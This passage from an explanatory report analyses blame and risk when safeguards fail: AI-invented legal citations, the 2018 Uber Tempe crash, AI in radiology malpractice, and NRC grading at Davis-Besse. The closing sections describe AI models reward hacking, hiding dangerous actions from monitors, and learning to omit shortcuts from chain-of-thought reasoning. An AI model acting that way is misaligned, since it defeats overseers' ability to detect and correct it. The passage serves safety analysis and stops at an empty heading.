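At least one other lawyer has argued, as Bonar did, that she deserved no penalty because her false citations had done no harm. *Is it OK if "Actual Authorities" Support the "Bogus" Proposition* (Berman, 2026) describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer told a federal court in Mississippi that she had broken no rule because her statements of the law were correct. She withdrew this defence at the hearing but still stressed that she had stated the law correctly. The court called the point irrelevant to whether she had broken the rule, and treated her attempt to minimise the violation as making it worse. It removed all four lawyers from the case, including one it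 described as a rubber stamp, and referred them for discipline.

The court quoted an earlier decision that called it "a stroke of pure luck" when real cases support the same point as the invented ones. The earlier court also worried that a lighter penalty would encourage lawyers who are confident of their conclusions to use AI without checking it. That worry seems right. Suppose a confident lawyer is correct about the law 95% of the time. If courts punished lawyers only when invented cases led to a wrong statement of the law, she would go unpunished for 19 out of 20 failures to check.

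It is less clear that the courts are punishing the right people. In all these cases, the penalties fell on the lawyers who submitted false citations, not on the judges who signed orders containing them. There are good reasons not to fine judges for legal errors, such as protecting their independence. But if the only consequence for a judge is having to redo the work, undoing the decision may be the main way to make judges check citations.

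### Should an invented case mean automatic reversal?

A month before the decision about Kyra, *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (Mixon, 2026) proposed that California courts should automatically reverse decisions based on invented cases, without analyzing prejudice. Mixon, the managing attorney of another California appeals court, argues that such decisions are impossible to review because "you cannot judge the route when you cannot trust the map". Similarly, one reason the U.S. Supreme Court has given for treating some errors as structural is that nobody can measure their effect.

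The title refers to the opposing rule, under which an appeals court upholds a correct result even if the trial judge reached it by bad reasoning. Lawyers compare the judge to a drunk coachman who still gets his passengers home. Sending a case back to the trial court wastes time if the law allows only one answer, and it punishes a winner who deserved to win.

The choice should depend partly on the kind of decision under review. English appeal judges decide legal questions for themselves, as Sweeting explained, so he could have read *Pilecki* and reached the same conclusion even if the false citations had misled the judge below. In June 2026 a Georgia appeals court found at least one invented case in an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. Berman, in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the court as calling it "regrettable" that the trial judge had missed the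 order's errors. But the appeals court did not ask for a new order. It ruled that the school district was immune from some of the claims, according to Elletson (2026) in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court*.

Mixon's argument is much stronger when the trial judge has to weigh competing considerations or decide which witnesses to believe. There may be no single right answer about who should have Kyra, so an appeals court can't check the result against the law. It would have to guess how much weight the commissioner would have given each person's well-being if nobody had mentioned *Twigg*.

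The time it takes to repeat the decision matters too. Suppose that writing a new order takes a judge two days, a new hearing with witnesses takes ten, and 5% of repeated decisions come out differently. Automatic reversal then takes 40 days of work for each changed decision if a new order is enough, and 200 if the witnesses have to testify again. Spending 40 days may be acceptable when someone is serving a life sentence, but 200 would be harder to justify in a dispute about a dog. A delay can also hurt the side that did nothing wrong.

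Automatic reversal without exceptions could also reward lawyers for staying silent. Under that rule, Torres would have won a new hearing because of citations that his own lawyer put in the order. A lawyer who expected to lose could notice an invented case in the other side's draft, say nothing, and use it on appeal. California's forfeiture rule prevents this, and can apply to anyone who had a chance to object to a draft order, whoever wrote it. Payne's lawyer received the prosecutor's draft two weeks before the judge signed it, but the Supreme Court of Georgia did not discuss whether the lawyer should have objected. Automatic reversal would probably need such a forfeiture rule, perhaps with an exception for criminal defendants, who would otherwise stay in prison because their lawyers were careless.

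Automatic reversal would still require an argument about causes, even though its appeal is that it seems to avoid one. Mixon would apply it when a decision "rests on" invented cases, so someone would have to determine whether an order rests on, for example, one invented case cited among thirty real ones. The test in *Payne* is simpler, because the court only had to find that the order contained numerous false citations. But that test also covers real cases that do not support the point, and lawyers were misreading cases long before AI. If every misread case led to reversal, appeals could again become the search for technical errors that harmless-error rules were meant to end. Automatic reversal should probably be limited to invented cases, because whether a case exists is a much clearer question than whether a lawyer has read it correctly.

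A company could treat invented evidence the same way. If an engineer approved an AI agent's code change based on test results the agent made up, and the real tests take an hour, the company should run them and review the change again rather than try to work out whether the engineer would have approved it anyway.

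## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: reconstructing what an attentive driver would have done

Investigators can often calculate what a car would have done if someone had braked, whereas nobody can determine how a judge would have reasoned without the false citations. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

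The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors, its cabin camera and tests at the site. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
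| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that the object will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Switches to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
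| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and begins a one-second wait | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

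Uber's engineers had added the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the wait, the software checked the hazard without braking or alerting the driver. Afterwards it would brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The design relied on Vasquez to intervene.

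### Could she have stopped?

The NTSB started its main calculation 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and the car was about 243 feet from the point of collision. Herzberg had just entered the next lane. The Board did not assume that an attentive driver would have noticed her as soon as the radar detected her, because the car was then finishing a curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane.

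Police tests showed that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (92% of gravitational acceleration) on that road. From 44 mph it would stop in 2.1 seconds. The Board concluded that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

That figure looks cautious. The Board seems to have subtracted the stopping time from the time left before impact, but a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed. Distance gives a better estimate:

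$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{(19.7\ \text{m/s})^2}{2\times 9.0\ \text{m/s}^2}\approx 21.5\ \text{m}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is its deceleration, and the distance $d$ is about 70 feet. A driver who noticed Herzberg from 243 feet away could have travelled another 173 feet before braking, which takes about 2.7 seconds at 44 mph.

The Tempe police assumed poorer visibility, estimating that 85% of motorists would have seen Herzberg from 143 feet away, according to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) reports that the police concluded a driver who reacted at that distance would have stopped 42.6 feet short of her.

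This result depends heavily on how fast the driver reacts. Equipment World's *Tempe Police* gives an estimated reaction time of half a second, during which the car would travel about 32 feet. Braking would take another 70 feet, so the car would stop about 41 feet short of Herzberg, close to the police figure. But a driver who took more than about 1.1 seconds to react would have reached her before stopping, and half a second is very quick for an unexpected hazard at night. With the NTSB's starting point, even a fairly slow driver would have stopped in time.

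The police also argued that the car could have missed Herzberg without stopping. By their calculation, braking would have given her an extra 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, and she needed only 2.1 feet to get clear. That margin is about six inches, so a small error in her estimated walking speed could change the conclusion. The evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash is strong mainly because the NTSB's calculation leaves a much larger margin. The NTSB wrote that such a driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

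### The video was too dark

The day after the crash, however, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said the collision would have been difficult to avoid "in any kind of mode", whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018).

Moir relied on video from the car, in which Herzberg becomes visible about two seconds before impact. The car was then about 125 feet away, so a driver would have had to start braking fully in less than a second to stop in time. Her conclusion was reasonable if the video showed what a driver would have seen.

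NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour and found visibility considerably better than in the video of the crash. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes like the victim's from 637 feet. A year after the crash, Polk (2019), the prosecutor then reviewing the case, wrote that the video was probably inaccurate and asked for an expert analysis of what the driver "would or should have seen".

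Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019) reports that the resulting study concluded Vasquez could have recognised a person crossing from 1,700 feet away, even without headlights. The study found no explanation for why the video was so dark. It is good evidence that darkness did not hide Herzberg, but 1,700 feet overstates the warning available. At 45 mph, the car was that far away about 26 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was almost certainly not yet in the road. The officer in the other test also knew where to look.

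Polk's phrase "would or should" contains two baselines. A driver who did the job properly should have seen Herzberg. Whether a typical safety driver would have seen her is less clear, because people are very bad at watching for rare failures in automated systems. Vasquez had completed this route in self-driving mode 73 times. The NTSB calls the resulting loss of vigilance *automation complacency*, and research suggests it worsens as the system gets more reliable.

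The first baseline is the right one for judging whether Vasquez did her job, but the second is more useful for judging Uber, which designed the job and chose how to supervise it. If most people in that seat would eventually stop paying attention, replacing Vasquez with another driver would not have made the system safe.

### Five ways to prevent one crash

Uber had several other chances to prevent the collision, and the evidence for some of them is about as good as the evidence about Vasquez.

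| Change | Evidence that it would have helped | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez watches the road | The NTSB's calculation leaves a driver 2 to 4 seconds to respond | It assumes steady attention |
| Uber leaves Volvo's emergency braking on | Volvo's simulation avoids the crash in 17 of 20 versions, and the impact is below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly |
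| Uber uses better software | Uber's simulation of its September 2018 version starts braking more than 4 seconds before impact | That version did not exist in March |
| Uber keeps a second operator in the car | The NTSB considered this a useful safeguard | The second operator might have been looking at a laptop |
| Uber checks the cabin videos | Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules | Nobody knows whether Vasquez's earlier videos would have given her away |

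The Volvo came with a factory-installed system that could detect pedestrians and brake for them. Uber switched it off in self-driving mode because the Volvo system's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the systems so both could run at once.

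Volvo had an interest in showing that its product would have worked, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the limit of its pedestrian protection. The 17 out of 20 can't be read as an 85% probability, because Volvo's engineers chose the 20 versions of Herzberg's movement. But the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

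Evidence about supervision is weaker, because more steps would have had to go right. Someone would have had to choose one of Vasquez's videos, find a violation and respond in a way that changed her behaviour or removed her from the job. Uber said it checked videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. It caught 18 operators, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Regular checks would probably have caught more operators, but not necessarily Vasquez.

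A strict but-for test considers each factor separately, so finding one cause does not make another factor any less of a cause. If an attentive Vasquez would have stopped the car, her inattention is a but-for cause. If Volvo's system would have prevented the crash while she was looking down, Uber's decision to disable it is one too. The software and the absence of a second operator could also be but-for causes, and Herzberg's decision to cross there plainly is one.

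This happens because the crash required all the safeguards to fail together. Nothing counted as harm under the but-for test in the earlier drone example, but here many failures count as causes and the test gives no way to rank them. The probabilities cannot serve as shares of responsibility either, because they can add up to more than 100%. If attention would have prevented the crash with 95% probability and automatic braking with 85%, those two alone total 180%.

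Comparing risks gives at least a partial ranking. Vasquez endangered people on the trips when she used her phone, whereas Uber disabled Volvo's braking whenever any of its 40 test cars in Tempe was driving itself. Her phone use may still have added more risk per mile. Ranking decisions by the total danger they created suggests different priorities from ranking them by risk per mile, which measures how carelessly one person behaved on a given trip.

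Vasquez's behaviour earlier that night also shows how much depended on luck. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her look down before the crash that killed Herzberg lasted about five seconds. The earlier lapse was probably more dangerous when it happened, but it would not count under an outcome standard.

### The driver pleaded guilty

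The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

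No calculation in the report produces this order. The Board even applied different standards to Vasquez and to Uber's design choices. Its finding about Vasquez is counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened if she had been attentive. For Uber, the Board found that the braking design and the decision to disable Volvo's system *increased the risks* of testing. A reader could easily take the counterfactual finding to mean greater responsibility, when the difference may partly reflect which question was easier to answer.

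The Board's job is to prevent future accidents, and the law does not let it assign blame. It named the driver's lapse as the main cause of the crash but addressed all six of its recommendations to the organisations that had designed and regulated the job. These findings are consistent, because the main cause of one crash may not be the best place to prevent the next. The recommendations included a proper safety management system at Uber and a requirement that companies show Arizona how they would handle inattentive drivers before testing there.

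Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. In March 2019 Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Because she gave no reasons, and a company can be a but-for cause of a death without having committed a crime, her decision is little evidence about causation. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

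The two offences correspond to different standards. For negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that the driver's negligence caused Herzberg's death, and the defence could have challenged every assumption about visibility and reaction time. Under Arizona law, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Nobody has to be hurt, so prosecutors don't have to prove that an attentive driver would have stopped. Because this was a plea agreement, we can't infer that prosecutors would have failed to prove negligent homicide.

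### How people judge an overseer who fails to step in

People seem naturally inclined to blame the driver more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

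The second result fits what happened in Tempe, where the software failed to recognise the danger and the human failed to intervene. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their systems. But we shouldn't use the experiment to explain the decision about Uber, because a prosecutor made that decision under rules of criminal liability that the participants did not have to apply.

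A human's mistake can also look worse when an AI got the answer right. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest and the patient died because treatment was delayed. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

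In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, 50% did when the AI had missed the bleeding too, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. If the five groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 260 people, so the six-point difference between the first two figures could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly three-quarters is too large to be chance.

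The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the jurors were not necessarily irrational. Ignoring a correct warning can be more careless than overlooking something unaided. The flag also shows that the bleeding was detectable, which makes it easier to believe that a careful radiologist would have found it. The flag deserves less weight if the AI often raises false alarms. A radiologist who sees ten false alarms for every real one has a much better reason to dismiss a flag than one who sees almost none.

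When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks this is because people otherwise assume AI is nearly perfect. A low error rate may also have made the AI's all-clear a better excuse for the radiologist's mistake.

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. The 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* read about one hypothetical case in which the AI flagged a scan as abnormal but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

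The second reading changed nothing for the patient, so a pure outcome standard would treat the two radiologists alike. The participants evidently gave credit for a more careful process. That seems sensible if a second reading usually catches more problems, but it could encourage hospitals to add readings that protect radiologists from lawsuits without helping patients. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

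Like the earlier studies of mock jurors, these experiments used short, fictional written cases instead of full trials. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that some legal systems have court-appointed experts determine liability, and these experts may judge an AI's advice differently. The cases also all end in harm, so they can't show how people would judge the same lapse if the patient had recovered.

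If real jurors react this way, the safest course for a radiologist is to agree with the AI whenever it flags something. Radiologists would then catch few of the AI's false alarms, and some patients would have unnecessary follow-up tests. Giving jurors the AI's false-alarm rate would at least let them distinguish a radiologist who ignored a reliable warning from one who made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong.

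## Davis-Besse: grading a lapse by the risk it created

On March 7, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel, where acid had eaten through six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which was not designed for the job, still held back the hot, pressurised cooling water. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, but it held, and no accident followed.

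The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, gave the lapse at Davis-Besse the worst grade on its scale. The NRC grades a lapse by how much it raised the chance of an accident, so its scale is a working example of a risk standard.

### What the inspections missed

The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid had let some of the water leak onto the steel. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) reports that one crack had probably been leaking for six to eight years. During a refuelling stop in 2000, the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, cleaned and inspected only part of the lid. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), it recorded that it had cleaned and inspected the whole lid, and restarted the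 reactor.

NRC inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated why this did not lead to action. Its report *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the inspectors did not understand what the signs could mean and did not fully report them. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

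In 2001, after another plant found large cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection meant shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling stop at the end of March. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to a mid-February inspection, partly because it had estimated that the risk of waiting was fairly low. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low and so uncertain that it had little value. Even that estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepts.

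The NRC later wrote that it would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known about the leak, and that FirstEnergy's inaccurate answers had helped keep the reactor running. This account is plausible but convenient for the NRC, whose officials also told GAO that fuller reports from the inspectors would have led to action only if the agency had considered the signs a significant safety concern.

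### How the NRC grades a lapse

In the first of three grading steps, NRC staff identify a *performance deficiency*, which is something the operator did badly. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the current grading manual, the deficiency must be the proximate cause of the weakened equipment. At Davis-Besse the deficiency was FirstEnergy's failure to carry out its programmes for controlling acid corrosion and correcting known problems, which resulted in the damaged lid. If equipment fails even though the operator did everything expected, the NRC counts the failure as part of the plant's normal risk and gives no grade. The NRC therefore uses a process standard to decide whether there was a lapse and a risk standard to decide how serious it was.

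Analysts then estimate how much the deficiency raised the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) describes the new annual figure as a weighted average of the time with the fault and the time without it. The increase is therefore

$$\Delta \text{CDF}=f\,(\text{CDF}_{\text{fault}}-\text{CDF}_{\text{baseline}})$$

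where $f$ is the fraction of the year for which the fault was present. For example, the NRC estimated that the danger of a cracked tube shooting out of the lid added about 5 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage over a year, but only 6 in a million over six weeks.

The last step turns the increase into a colour:

| Grade | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
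| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | High |

A second scale covers large, early releases of radiation, with thresholds ten times lower. Worse grades bring more inspections. Before a grade above green becomes final, the operator can respond in writing or at a public conference, and it can appeal afterwards.

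### A serious grade without an accident

The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003) graded the damaged lid. Two other faults existed at the same time. Debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the emergency sump, a pit that collects leaked water for pumps to return to the reactor. Debris in that water could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. In its 2005 analysis, the NRC estimated that the three faults together had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over the year before the discovery, making core damage about a hundred times as likely as normal.

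Most of this probability came from one sequence of events. The lid bursts and causes a large leak, the sump clogs, and the pumps cannot keep the reactor cool. The analysts put the chance of a large leak during the year at 2.6%, the chance that the sump would then clog at 20%, and the chance that the pumps would fail to cope with a clogged sump at 80%:

$$0.026\times0.2\times0.8\approx0.0042$$

The risk from this sequence alone is about 42 times the threshold for red. That figure combines the lid with the sump, while the official grade covered only the lid. But the NRC's best estimate for the lid alone was 6 in 10,000, which is still red.

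The analysts started from experts' estimates of the cavity's size a year before the discovery and simulated how it might have grown. The lid lasted the whole year in about 80% of the simulations. If they had instead used the cavity's exact size and the lining's exact strength, they would have had to conclude that the lid was certain to hold until February 2002, because it did. A risk standard therefore has to specify which facts the analysts may use. The simulation seems right for judging FirstEnergy, since nobody at the plant knew that the lining would be strong enough.

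Luck still affects the result of the NRC's method. If a deficiency causes an event such as a leak, the NRC sets the probability of that event to 1. In the calculation above, replacing 2.6% with 1 would raise the result from 0.0042 to 0.16, although FirstEnergy would have behaved no worse. That is reasonable for measuring how close the plant came to an accident, but harder to defend as a measure of how carelessly the operator behaved.

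### A fine for more than the risk

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. The NRC does not usually fine operators for graded lapses without actual consequences, but it made an exception because of the danger and FirstEnergy's "particularly poor performance". Of that, $5 million was for running the reactor with the leak. The rest was for deliberate violations, including the false cleaning records and the misleading answers in 2001.

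The maximum legal fine for running with the leak was about $75 million. The NRC said it wanted to deter rather than punish, and it considered what the long shutdown had already cost FirstEnergy. GAO put the cost of the shutdown and restart preparations at about $640 million, so the fine added less than 1% to FirstEnergy's losses. Other operators probably learned more from the shutdown than from the fine.

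The grade and the fine therefore served different purposes. An honest operator whose lid had corroded just as badly could have received the same red grade, but the NRC would have had much less reason to fine it. The scale also does not apply to the NRC's own lapses. GAO criticised the agency for missing the corrosion, but nobody estimated how much its inspectors' failure to report the signs had raised the risk.

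### How far to trust the number

The estimate of 6 in 1,000 depends on a model of the plant and on expert judgment. When the analysts changed their assumptions about the leak, the sump and the pumps, the estimate ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 100. The NRC considered the highest figure unrealistic because, to get it, the analysts had assumed the sump was certain to fail. The analysts also warned that different experts, or different questions to the same experts, might have produced different results.

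For the lid alone, the estimates ranged from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. That whole range is red, so the uncertainty didn't affect the grade. The yellow and white bands each span a factor of ten, which helps keep moderate errors from changing a grade, though such errors can still change it near a boundary. The NRC graded the sump yellow, although its later best estimate for the sump alone was only about 1 in a million, far below the yellow range. It defended the grade by citing the uncertainty and the higher results under other assumptions.

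A fault missing from the model is a larger danger than a doubtful number. An analyst can test the number by trying higher and lower values, but that does not help with a fault nobody has found. When the NRC estimated the risk of delaying the shutdown, it did not know about the cavity, which the 2005 analysis shows was much more dangerous than a tube shooting out of the lid.

Operators have a reason to dispute the numbers, because a worse grade means more inspections. FirstEnergy accepted the red grade but objected to the assumption that the cavity might have grown by seven inches a year in its final stage. Its own report had estimated an average of two inches a year and at most four at the end. The NRC replied that two experiments under similar conditions had produced the seven-inch rate, which it was using only as an upper bound. The evidence did not settle how fast the steel had corroded.

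The NRC handles such disputes by requiring its staff to justify any grade above green, but not to prove every assumption. The staff aim to finish within 255 days of identifying a problem, using the best information available by then. This seems sensible for deciding how many extra inspections a plant needs, but a judge deciding whether to send someone to prison should expect better evidence.

Management failures are harder to model than a broken pump. FirstEnergy had closed several reports about acid on the lid without finding where the acid came from. A company that does this may be neglecting other equipment too, but there is no obvious way to include that habit in the model. For lapses that are hard to quantify, the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) allows staff to rely on qualitative criteria. That is better than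 inventing a number, but two people may weigh the same criteria differently.

GAO wanted the NRC to look for early signs that an operator's approach to safety was getting worse. The NRC refused, partly because it thought doing so would draw it into managing the plants. Its concern about its role was reasonable, but by the time poor management shows up as damaged equipment, the risk may already be high.

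### Faults that make each other worse

The NRC normally grades each deficiency as if the others did not exist. This is fair to an operator in one respect, because a minor lapse does not become serious just because something unrelated was broken that week. But it can badly understate the danger to the plant.

| Fault | Best estimate of the added probability of core damage over a year |
|---|---|
| Damaged lid alone | 6 in 10,000 |
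| Sump alone | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| High-pressure pumps alone | About 3 in 1,000,000 |
| All three together | 6 in 1,000 |

The separate risk figures add up to only about a tenth of the combined one. The sump matters little while large leaks are very rare, but a weak lid makes them much more likely. Part of the gap also arises because the NRC used an older, more optimistic figure for the sump when it assessed the lid alone.

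How staff describe a deficiency can change its grade. The NRC assesses the combined risk of several faults if one deficiency caused them all, but assesses each fault separately if each has its own cause. The pumps at Davis-Besse had an original design flaw, so it would have been wrong to attribute all three faults to the corrosion programme. If one bad management decision had caused all three, the NRC would have calculated a much higher risk for the same faults.

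### When a near miss looks like a success

A year without an accident is very weak evidence that a plant is safe. The NRC estimated that Davis-Besse had about a 99.4% chance of avoiding core damage in the year before the discovery, compared with about 99.99% in normal condition, so a year without core damage was almost equally likely either way.

People nevertheless tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, and clearly lower after a failure. The NASA participants matter because people who work on space missions might be expected to be more alert to luck than students.

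In effect, the participants gave the manager credit for luck. Arguably, the near miss should even count against the manager, since it reveals a danger that an uneventful mission might have hidden.

In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose between a safer and a riskier option. Everyone saw data about past failures, and some also learned about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses were more willing to take the risk, apparently because the situation felt safer. Taking more risk is reasonable if a reliable safeguard prevented the earlier failures, but not if luck did. Reports of near misses should therefore record what prevented the harm, or readers may draw the wrong lesson.

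### What a grade for AI monitors would need

To grade a missed warning the same way, a company would need to know how often the AI system attempts dangerous actions, how often the monitor misses them, and how often later safeguards fail to stop the ones it misses. Multiplying these gives the expected number of dangerous actions that get through.

Companies already measure miss rates, but mostly on artificial test cases. OpenAI's reviewing agent missed 9.7% of these. Real dangerous actions may be harder to recognise, especially if an AI system is trying to hide them.

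It is harder to measure how often dangerous actions are attempted, because the monitor finds only some of them. Suppose that all 7 actions the agent refused in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot were dangerous, and that no dangerous action bypassed the review. If the review misses 9.7% of dangerous actions, there were about 7.8, and fewer than one got through. If it misses 50% in real cases, there were 14, and 7 got through. The same log fits both cases, though the number of dangerous actions that got through differs roughly ninefold. A company could narrow this range by having people thoroughly check a random sample of the actions the monitor approved, but the sample would need to be very large if dangerous actions are this rare. Incident reports, which some laws now require, would add information about the failures someone noticed.

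The independence of later safeguards is probably the least well measured of the three. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous changes and a later test also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both. But if the test misses half the changes the monitor missed, perhaps because both are built on similar AI models, 5% get through. Human reviewers who rely on the monitor's approval are not independent of it either.

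The nuclear industry made a mistake of this kind with sumps. For years, the NRC's standard models put the sump's chance of failing at 1 in 20,000. Later research suggested that the chance could be far higher after a large leak, which is when the sump is needed, because the escaping water can tear loose debris that clogs it. AI companies can look for similar problems by planting harmless faults and counting how many of the faults missed by the monitor also get past the later checks.

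They would also have to decide what to count as harm. The NRC can compare very different lapses because it measures them all by the chance of core damage. An AI agent might delete a customer's files, leak a password or help with a cyberattack, and there is no agreed way to put these on one scale. A company could start with a separate scale for each kind of harm. It would also have to repeat its measurements whenever it changed the model or the monitor, and these change far more often than reactor designs do.

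## Training errors that exposed models' reasoning to grading

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Its *monitorability* is how well a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed a training error that could have made a model's chain of thought less monitorable. This damage is hard to notice because when a model stops mentioning a problem in its reasoning, the text looks much like that of a model that never had the problem.

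### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times. A *grader*, which may be a simple program or another AI model, scores each attempt (an *episode*), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models sometimes learn *reward hacking*, or getting a good score through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose, such as making a test pass without fixing the program.

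A grader that sees the reasoning can mark a model down for writing that it plans to take a shortcut. The score then improves if the model stops taking shortcuts, or if it keeps taking them but stops mentioning them. If the finished work looks the same either way, training rewards both changes equally. Developers who want to keep learning from the reasoning therefore try to keep it out of the score, even when its content is alarming.

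Developers have a good reason to protect the monitorability of models' reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught reward hacking much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. Researchers from several organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this advantage may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".

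Reasoning text is often incomplete. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for a Google DeepMind safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say the gaps tend to appear on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. On a hard task the model needs the text to reach the answer, so the text should be informative. This argument seems right for plans that take many steps to work out. It gives much less assurance that a model will include remarks it could omit without doing worse at the task, such as a comment about its own motives.

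### What the three companies disclosed

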